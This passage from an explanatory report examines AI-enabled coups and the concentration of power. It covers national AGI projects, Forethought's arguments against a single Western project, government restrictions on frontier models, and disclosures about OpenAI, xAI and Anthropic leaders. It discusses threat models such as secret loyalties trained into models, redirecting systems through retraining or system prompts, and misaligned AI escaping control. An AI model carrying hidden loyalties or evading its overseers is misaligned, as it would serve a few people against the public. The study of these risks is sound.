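The commissioners also left open who would control the finished system. Kuiken said the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did with industry, and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". Private firms ran much of the Manhattan Project under contract, but the government owned the plants and the bombs. A contract for AGI might give the government the model itself, or only the right to use it on the company's terms.

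When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". Neither his answer nor the recommendation addresses the possibility that an American official would use the system against American democracy.

### Stargate, federal land and the Genesis Mission

During 2025 the White House and the Energy Department backed three large AI efforts.

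| Effort | Date | Who pays | Who controls the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | January | Private investors and an Abu Dhabi investment firm | OpenAI |
| Data centres on Energy Department land | April | The companies that build them | The companies that use them |
| Genesis Mission | November | The government, if Congress provides the money, with help from partners | The Energy Secretary runs the government's platform |

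Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January, the day after his inauguration, with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank beside him. The companies planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations. MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, was also among the first funders. Elon Musk, a rival of OpenAI's and by then the public face of DOGE, posted within hours that the companies did not have the money.

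OpenAI described AGI as part of Stargate's purpose, which made Stargate part of a private AGI project. The government contributed mostly prestige and a promise to use emergency powers to help the companies generate electricity. The day before he endorsed Stargate, Trump had revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The order had been one of the government's few formal ways of learning what such companies had built.

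Officials at the Energy Department, which grew out of the Manhattan Project, often compared AI development to that project. In April 2025 the department listed 16 sites on its land where companies could build data centres, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the global race for AI dominance the next Manhattan Project. But the department was offering only sites and easier access to electricity. It would have some leverage as a landlord, because it could refuse tenants or set conditions in their leases, but it could not direct their research.

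The government came closest to running a project of its own with the Genesis Mission, which Trump created on 24 November. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Energy Secretary to build a secure platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific datasets, and AI models for particular sciences. AI agents on the platform would test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. The order gave the secretary 60 days to list at least twenty scientific problems, in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

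The platform continues a policy from earlier in the year. Hendrix (2025) points out in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* that the administration's July AI plan had already promised to assemble the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI. McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that officials also compared the mission to the Apollo programme. But an executive order cannot appropriate money, and this one repeatedly makes the work "subject to available appropriations", so the mission's budget was not assured despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project.

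The order creates a programme to use AI in science and never mentions AGI. It invites the AI companies to join as partners, with rules on who owns the results, but does not merge them or put their best models under government control. Still, it would give the government a secure place to train and run large models, which a later administration could put to other uses. The secretary may choose a political appointee to run the mission day to day and must report on it each year to the president, but the order does not require a report to Congress.

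### The case for a single project

Two weeks after the Commission's report, Forethought published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on the broader question of what would change if governments merged the leading Western projects into one. The researchers call the note rough and say they are less confident in it than in their usual work. They examine the main arguments for centralisation and find most of them weaker than they first appear.

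One argument for a single project is that its AI models would be harder to steal. Training a model produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file and has enough computers can run the model. A single project would have fewer security systems to protect, more money to spend on them, and probably help from the government's best security experts. Forethought accepts that theft would probably be harder. But a single project would also be a more valuable target, so thieves might attack sooner and with greater effort, and a big enough project could have more buildings and employees to exploit than several small ones combined. The government could instead protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

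The net effect depends on who is trying to steal the technology. Stronger defences would stop criminals and weaker states that might otherwise get hold of dangerous technology, but China's government has far more resources and would have more reason to try to steal it. Forethought therefore thinks centralisation may do more to prevent the spread of dangerous AI than to keep it from China.

Another argument for a single project is that companies neglect safety when they race one another. It would have no Western competitor, though teams inside it might still compete. Forethought replies that regulation could slow a race among companies. It adds that competition can sometimes improve safety, since companies have a reason to examine each other's products and to look more responsible than their rivals.

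The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to analyse. If a merger sped up American work, the United States might build a larger lead and then use part of it for safety, slowing down when the systems became dangerous. Forethought lists several ways this could fail. China might merge its own projects in response. A national project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, or China might try to slow it by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. And if the government had presented the project to the public as a race against China, a president would find it politically hard to pause, however large the lead.

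Another argument for centralisation is that if every project has some chance of building a misaligned system that escapes control, more projects mean more chances of disaster. People who think alignment is likely to fail give this argument a lot of weight. Forethought's paper puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, and acknowledges that someone more worried about it could reasonably reach a different view of centralisation.

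The political argument for a national project is that AGI could give its owner enormous power, and nobody elected the chief executives of AI companies. A public project would answer to a president whom voters can remove and to a Congress that controls its budget. This argument depends on those checks working, and several of them weakened in 2025.

### The case against

Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would almost automatically create the exclusive access that Forethought's later paper "AI-Enabled Coups" describes. Competing companies have to sell their best systems, or something close to them, to keep their customers. A project without competitors could keep its best systems to itself for as long as its managers liked, leaving everyone else with weaker ones.

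Merging the projects would also remove the outsiders best placed to notice misconduct, because a national project would employ most of the relevant experts. Finding a secret loyalty in a frontier model takes expertise and probably an AI system nearly as good as the suspect one. Rival companies have both, and they have a commercial reason to embarrass each other.

Forethought also argues that the government would be more closely involved in one project than in several, because the president has limited attention and can follow one project far more closely than half a dozen. The project would gain the government's legal powers and the government would gain the project's AI, and each would be less able to restrain the other.

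Supporters of a national project often argue that centralisation is coming anyway, so it should be designed well and early. Forethought agrees that early design would be wise if centralisation were certain, but thinks it is far from certain. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. Competition law also discourages monopolies. A government that wants influence over AI for security reasons can get it through contracts and partnerships, as the Pentagon did with several companies at once in 2025.

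I should not overstate how settled this is. 

Forethought's researchers say they are very uncertain overall, but they think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement, one project or several, matters more than the number of projects. Their firmest advice is that anyone "very confident that centralizing would be good" should be less confident.

### How rivals might respond

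In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) object to a national project on different grounds. They argue that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, assumes that other powers would let one country gain a permanent advantage over them. They think China would more likely treat the project as a threat to its survival and try to stop it, first by spying and cyber attacks on the training, and in the extreme case by bombing the data centres. Satellites could easily find the data centres, so the project could not stay secret as the original Manhattan Project largely did.

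The objection is strong against an openly declared race for dominance, but it is a weaker argument for leaving the work to companies, because a rival that feared American superintelligence would fear it whoever owned the data centre. Stargate announced its ambitions at the White House, and a foreign government might not see much difference between that and a state project. A formal national project would, however, make the state's intent clear, which makes it harder for the rival to assume the best.

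An international project might give rivals less reason for sabotage. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores whether several governments should develop AGI together, though it is presented as unfinished work, with no current plans to continue that line of research. Sharing control among governments would make it harder for one leader to redirect the system, but the consequences would be worse if the sharing failed. *AGI and World Government*, another Forethought note, suggests that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone having planned it.

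### Coup-proofing a project

"AI-Enabled Coups" advises governments not to centralise AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to coup-proof any centralised project they plan. The earlier research note gives some idea of what this could involve. The government could confine the project to the most expensive stage of training and to safety tests, and require it to give several private companies access to models nearly as good as its best. Those companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. The law could also bar the project from earning money, buying advertising, investing in the media or lobbying politicians, and require it to publish what its systems can do.

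Forethought does not consider its own list sufficient. A company shares its technology because it would otherwise lose business, but a national project would share it only because a policy required it, and whoever ran the project could try to change that policy. Forethought asks what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had become powerful, and it had not seen a convincing answer.

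Congress might have put the project under an independent board as a safeguard, but after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the board's members at will. Protection would therefore have to come mainly from outside the executive branch, for example from a rule requiring the project to give congressional auditors access to its models, or from rival systems that the president does not control.

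### One president or three companies

Suppose that in 2030 AI systems can do the work of the best strategists, hackers and weapons engineers. A national project under the president might have the only such system in the United States, or three companies might have systems of about equal ability, with public inspectors overseeing them. The two arrangements differ in who could copy, redirect or withhold a system.

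A president in charge of the national project could order a copy of the model's weights for the White House or the army, with its own instructions and fewer safeguards. Staff who thought this was illegal would be working under the attorney general's interpretation of the law. If there were three companies instead, a chief executive could copy only his own company's model, and a president would have to persuade or compel a company to hand one over. The company could go to court first. A single project would probably be better protected against outside theft, because foreign thieves would have three companies to target and would need to succeed only once.

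Redirecting a system means changing whom it serves, by retraining it or rewriting its system prompt. The president could redirect the national project's system with the help of a few trusted engineers, and nobody outside the project would have an AI good enough to test it thoroughly. A chief executive could secretly do the same at one of the three companies, but would then have to get the altered model past inspectors, who could examine it with the other two companies' systems. If the chief executive tried to use the model in a coup, the government could use those systems to resist.

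This protection lasts only while the three have similar capabilities. If one company automated its research first and pulled far ahead, its rivals could no longer check its work or defend against it. Forethought has suggested making a leading company sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. That would limit the lead, but it would also create more copies of powerful models for thieves to steal.

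The president could withhold the national system from Congress, the courts, the press or an opposition party simply by cutting off their accounts, and they would have no other provider. With three companies, a customer refused by one could turn to another. But a government with legal power over all three could tell each whom to serve, leaving customers no better off than under a single project.

The public inspectors are the weak part of the second arrangement. If they belong to an executive agency, the president can probably replace them, as he replaced the inspectors general. Three companies under such oversight still offer more protection than one against a coup by a company's chief executive, and their independence also makes a coup harder for a president. But most of that protection comes from having rivals with comparable systems, since inspectors who can lose their jobs for objecting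 add rather little.

### The order to restrict Fable

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to AI without owning any AI company. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive covering its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to deny access to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not readily separate them from other users, so it switched off both models for all customers.

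The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed they knew of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Two weeks later, according to Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Department let named organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign staff, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June it lifted all the controls.

The government had reason to act quickly if foreign adversaries could misuse the models, and the restrictions lasted less than three weeks. But the process was informal. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

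The legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules restrict the release of technology to foreigners, but a customer who types questions into a model receives only its answers, not the model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that some answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make other controlled goods. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog replies that the letter restricted the models and did not identify any such answers or goods.

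At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described his department's work with Anthropic as an effort to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

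These events showed that a government can decide who gets the most capable AI while the companies remain private and competitive, although they gave no official a copy of a model or a way to change its loyalties. If officials kept a list of approved customers for longer and chose the names for political reasons, they would create exclusive access without a national AGI project. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about the government's motives after its dispute with the Pentagon.

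### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By autumn the companies had reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and some of their leaders were calling for a slower pace. Trump preferred voluntary promises to regulation. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that technology executives signed a White House accord in late September, agreeing to have independent auditors assess whether their AI systems work as intended and to try to keep their tools from hacking into systems. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

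Independent auditors could be a useful check on a company, but the wording suits accidents better than coups, because a system with a secret loyalty would be working as one of its designers intended. Auditors would catch it only if they compared the system's behaviour with what the company had told the public, and looked for intentions an executive had hidden from colleagues.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. The name follows his 29 September order that agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force with the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of OPM. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes Trump's statement that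 the Force will report to "the President of the United States (ME!)" and to his chief of staff.

The Force is a committee, and nobody has asked it to build AGI or take charge of a company's models. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the government. It will also review how companies and agencies report breaches and other failures, and suggest better responses under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration does not present it as a conventional regulator.

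The choice of leaders matters more than the committee's formal powers. The leaders together oversee intelligence, competition law, military technology and the federal workforce, and the president can dismiss any of them. Coordination among them is reasonable, since a lack of it hurt the Fable decision. But if the Force recommended a permanent system for approving models and customers, and officials ran it from the White House, the president would gain much of the control over access that a national project would give him. He would not gain control over how the companies train their models.

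Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already explained why he would not trust a government's good intentions with such control. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he named the Chinese government as his greatest concern and argued that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves. He also warned that democracies might turn it on their own citizens and, like Forethought, expected AI to reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government needs to do so. By this reasoning, no single government, elected or not, could safely have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Amodei had the same worry about AI companies, including his own.

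## Disclosures about the leaders of AI companies

In 2017, before Amodei co-founded Anthropic and while OpenAI was still a small nonprofit laboratory, OpenAI's founders told one another they worried that an AI company might seize power. Their emails became public in late 2024, and over the next two years two books, a sworn deposition and a trial revealed a great deal about how a few executives had treated their colleagues and boards.

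Most of this material concerns Sam Altman and Elon Musk, because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and the lawsuit made private documents public. Far less correspondence has been published from executives at companies that nobody sued, so the published documents don't reliably show which leaders are the most secretive or ambitious.

### The 2017 emails

OpenAI began partly as a defence against one company controlling AI. In May 2015 Altman told Musk he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In 2016 Musk complained of the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" of DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails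 from 2016*.

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. In July one of them, Greg Brockman, sent Musk a plan in which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, then become a for-profit company, and at an unspecified date turn into a "government project". The founders spent the next weeks negotiating over who would control the company.

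OpenAI (2024) published its account of those negotiations on 13 December 2024, about a month after Musk's lawsuit had made some of the same emails public. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. In an email to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and later OpenAI's chief scientist, Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would in effect hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but this would "change quickly" as the board grew to twelve or perhaps sixteen members. With sixteen, he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they invited to the board opposed them.

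The voting rules undercut that promise. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could keep a newcomer out. Once Musk had filled his four seats, his appointees could have stopped the board from growing and preserved his majority of four votes out of seven for as long as they liked. Musk may not have intended this, and he described the plan as only approximately right.

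On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but the negotiations had convinced them that it mattered a great deal to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while saying that he hated the role. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", and wrote that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure "where you could become a dictator if you ...".

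Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman as well. They didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his "political goals". They did not name the goals, though Altman had reportedly considered running for governor of California that year. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* treats these questions as the main news in the emails. But Sutskever and Brockman also praised Altman as a real counterbalance to Musk, and admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they were thinking about their shares.

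Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he would be paying for them "to create a startup". Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk stepped down as co-chair in February 2018, after failing to persuade the others to merge OpenAI with his car company, Tesla. He founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

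OpenAI selected and published these messages to discredit Musk, who was suing it. Still, the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit, which makes them better evidence than later recollections. Sutskever and Brockman argued that Musk's intentions could change as AGI came closer, and that a company should not depend on them. They did not accuse him of planning a dictatorship.

### Why OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

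Altman became chief executive of OpenAI in 2019. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed him, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it. The board gave no details (Fortune, 2023), and he returned within five days. Two books published in May 2025 gave many of the details it had left out.

In *The Optimist*, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey describes several incidents involving OpenAI's board. Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had approved three changes to the GPT-4 model. Helen Toner, an independent director, asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Board members also learned by chance, from an employee, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. After a director heard at a dinner party that something was odd about OpenAI's investment fund for start-ups, the board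 discovered that Altman personally owned it. OpenAI said that the arrangement was temporary and that Altman earned nothing from it.

Hagey also reports that Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said a later model could skip the safety review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with about 260 people, covers many of the same events and describes how Sutskever and Murati each took their concerns to the independent directors. In Hao's account, Sutskever told them he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". OpenAI declined to cooperate with Hao. Shortly before the books came out, Altman wrote on X that no book would get everything right, and that he had taken part in Hagey's because she was at least trying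 to.

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and the transcript became public about a month later. His testimony centred on a 52-page memo he had written for the directors in 2023, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirms that he included screenshots of messages as evidence and says that most of the screenshots came from Murati. He had not checked some of her claims with the people involved, and he said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is.

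His admission also affects the other accounts, because the memo and the parts of the books that describe the same evidence rely heavily on what one executive saved and reported. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The incident with the safety panel is better supported because Toner checked it herself.

OpenAI's main reply was a summary, published in March 2024, of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between him and the board, and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders cannot tell how the firm dealt with each allegation.

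*Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025) reports that the board also seriously discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive. Sutskever testified that he was unhappy with the idea. A merger might have put a more trusted person in charge, but it would also have combined two of the leading AI developers under one leader, making exclusive access more likely whoever that leader was.

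### The OpenAI Files

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a large online collection of material about OpenAI's leadership, safety practices and plans to restructure. It brought together court filings, news reports and former employees' statements, nearly all of them already public, so that readers could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it later did.

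Some of its allegations concern conflicts of interest. Altman owned stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI or might benefit from its growth. He has said that he had no direct shares in OpenAI and ran it because he loved the work. Such investments are common among technology executives and suggest a financial motive more than a political one.

The disclosures about departing employees are more relevant to coups. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. When the news site Vox reported this, Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat. Vox then found the provision in company documents he had signed. Executives sign many papers without reading them closely, so the signature does not prove that he lied. OpenAI dropped the provision and released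 former employees from their agreements.

Forethought's argument relies on insiders to notice a secret loyalty and report it. An agreement that could take most of an engineer's savings if she spoke out would have given her a strong reason to stay quiet, whatever its original purpose.

OpenAI later used the Musk lawsuit to demand documents from several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was secretly funding its critics. That was a legitimate question in the lawsuit, but some subpoenas also asked for the groups' communications about OpenAI's restructuring. The Midas Project denied taking money from Musk. Joshua Achiam, who led work on OpenAI's mission, publicly criticised the company over the subpoenas.

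### The fight over OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's founders had argued about control, and the issue arose again in a new form when the company tried to change its legal structure. Since 2019, a nonprofit board had controlled a company whose investors could earn only a limited return, and any profit above the limit would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said this made it hard to raise the enormous sums it needed.

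On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that earns profits for its shareholders but must also weigh a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit would no longer run the business. It would instead receive shares and spend its money on charitable work in areas such as health and education.

| | From 2019 | Proposed in December 2024 | Agreed in October 2025 |
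|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board | The new corporation | The nonprofit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | All profit above the caps | Shares, at a value set by advisers | About 26 per cent, and more if the share price rises enough |

Musk asked a court to block OpenAI's restructuring, and in February 2025 he led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Altman refused, and joked that OpenAI would buy Twitter from Musk for a tenth of that. Musk's objection had some merit, but he also owned a competitor and had once sought control of OpenAI.

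Other objectors had less to gain. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's case, arguing that the nonprofit's control was central to the promises OpenAI made when recruiting them. In April a group that included former staff and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wrote to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, who supervise charities in their states. The signatories argued that a charity set up to keep AGI safe for humanity could not sell its control over AGI, because no sum of money would let it do the same job without that control.

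On 5 May, OpenAI backed down and said it had decided, after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general, to leave the nonprofit in control. The final agreement, announced on 28 October, lets the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoint every director of the corporation and remove any of them. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the shares, and employees and other investors received most of the rest.

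The foundation thus kept considerable formal power. But when the agreement took effect, all of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the corporation's board, except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. A director who has just approved a product as a member of one board is unlikely to reverse that decision as a member of the other. The attorneys general required slightly more separation between the boards within a year, and they can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. Because these state officials do not answer to OpenAI or to the president, they are probably the agreement's best protection against a chief executive who wants to escape supervision.

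### What the trial settled

Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He asked the court to award up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, end the for-profit structure and, as Ruwitch (2026) reports, remove both men from their posts.

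Sutskever repeated his accusations in court. He testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and that he had thought about removing Altman for at least that long. Toner testified that no single incident had caused the dismissal and that the directors had seen a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his "resistance of board oversight", as quoted by Fortune (2026). Altman portrayed Musk as bent on controlling OpenAI.

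The three-week trial ended on 18 May, when the nine jurors decided after less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its promises, according to Fortune (2026).

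The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out, or whether Altman had lied to his board. The trial also didn't explore what might happen if one person controlled AGI. Musk spent much of his first two days of testimony warning that AI could kill everyone, and on the third the judge barred the subject, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) concluded that the trial had exposed the "flaws and outsize ambitions" of the few billionaires directing AI. That describes the testimony fairly, but the court made no finding about anyone's character.

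In one document from the case, a message written about two and a half years after GPT-3, which would be late 2022, someone at OpenAI proposed releasing a model before a competitor, Stability, did so. The writer thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Internal Tech Emails, an archive of company documents from court filings, published the message. Many businesses try to discourage new competitors, and OpenAI would have done so by giving technology away. But Forethought counts on rival developers to keep one another in check, and the writer saw having fewer of them as a benefit.

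### Anthropic's "god in a box"

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more safely, and Amodei has often spoken against the concentration of power. In a 2025 interview he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making the decisions about AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. In November 2026 an internal document raised questions about Anthropic's own aims.

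On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic expected humanity to hand some authority to superintelligent systems, and that some thought it should. She relied mostly on unnamed sources. She also cited a slide several years old, revealed in litigation she did not identify. She said the slide described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

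The newsletter Obsolete, a severe critic of the industry, quotes the slide more fully and attributes it to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Kaplan asked what "our vision for a better world" was in 5, 10 and 15 years, and added the words about a god in a box in brackets after the question. Next to the 15 he wrote "=infinity!?". The slide reads more like a prompt for discussion, possibly a joking one, than a company's settled aim. Even if it was a joke, it suggests that at least one founder had thought about AI as a ruler.

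Amodei replied the same day in a long post on X that did not mention the slide. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces the post. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Autocrats, he wrote, have always claimed to decide faster or better than democracies, and even if they were right, legitimacy and self-determination would matter more. He wrote that the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He added that he had already opposed AI companies seizing power, and that this would cover a company that seized power and then gave it to its AI.

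Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reported his denial alongside earlier remarks, including one from February that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. His distinction covers most of these remarks but is less clear when a job involves authority over people. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accuses competitors of "vibes-based" positioning because they talk about human control while selling much the same products. Those competitors had a reason to embarrass Anthropic, which had first sold shares to the public the week before.

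Obsolete objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all, and that Amodei has already decided this for everyone. It cites a September interview in which CBS asked Amodei whether he would give the technology to the government. Amodei feared that one government could abuse it as easily as one company, and preferred some form of joint oversight by several democracies, which he said would take years. Obsolete criticizes Anthropic because it may build very powerful AI before any such oversight exists, and so hold the power in the meantime. This criticism seems to deserve a fuller answer than Amodei has given, though a company that stopped would leave the same power to its competitors.

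The slide is only loosely connected to AI-enabled coups, because in Kaplan's phrase the AI itself is the ruler. But AI researchers use "box" for the confinement that keeps a system under its makers' control, and whoever controlled the box might control the god, though the slide does not specify who that would be.

### From ambition to a coup

None of these documents describes a plan to take over a state. This is only weak evidence of innocence, since a careful plotter would not write one down. But nearly everything in them can be explained more simply by the fact that founders usually want to control their companies and chief executives often keep things from their boards, and very few of them go on to attack a government. Musk's government role at DOGE added political power to his control of xAI, but he made his demands in 2017, long before he had that role, and they concerned a laboratory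 with a few dozen employees.

The disclosures are more useful for judging whether anyone should trust these leaders with exclusive access. The reports that Altman misdescribed safety reviews matter more for that judgment than the arguments over titles and shares. A chief executive who wanted to build a secret loyalty into an AI system would need colleagues to believe that the system had passed checks it had not passed. Toner's account suggests that a director could catch such a false claim by asking for the paperwork, and that a board that didn't ask would have missed it.

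Sutskever and Brockman argued in 2017 that the structure would let Musk become a dictator, whether or not he wanted to be one. That reasoning holds up better than any judgement about one man's motives, and it applies equally to Altman, Amodei or whoever succeeds them. Distrust of a particular person can even make matters worse. The founders created OpenAI because they did not trust Google, Musk sought control of it while fearing Hassabis, and Amodei and his colleagues left to start another company. Each had reasons, but each added a competitor to the race. This is partly offset because more competitors make it harder for one company to have exclusive access.

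### How the staff overruled the board

Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 is the best evidence of how much power a frontier AI company's leaders had. The board had the legal right to dismiss him and did so, but more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without him. Investors also pressed for his return. Altman came back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

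Singh's theory of military coups fits these events rather well. An employee who signed the letter alone would have risked her job, but each new signature made signing safer, until the few who had not signed were the ones at risk. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. He testified in 2026 that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

This was reassuring because a handful of people with formal authority could not run the company against the wishes of its staff. It was also worrying, because employees can stop a leader only if they know what he is doing and object to it. The board had dismissed the chief executive for a lack of candour but told the staff almost nothing about its reasons, and they used their power to restore him.

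The 700 signatories' power also depended on OpenAI needing them. In 2017, Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought that once a company was on track to build AGI, it would matter much more than any individual in it. In 2023, Musk's view was still the better one. By September 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to the company's share sale filing, cited by The Straits Times. People still directed that work, and Amodei says it would not be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision. But if AI systems could do the research unaided, a chief executive could dismiss all 700 signatories and continue the work without them.

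## Changes to Grok's instructions and its adoption by government

A single employee could sometimes change what a chatbot told all its users, and xAI said this had happened with its chatbot, Grok. Grok has its own app and also answers questions on X, Musk's social network, where people tag it under posts to ask whether they are true. Four times in 2025, users caught Grok giving slanted or bizarre answers about politics, or consulting odd sources for them, and xAI had to explain why. The federal government began using Grok during the same months.

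### Instructions and training

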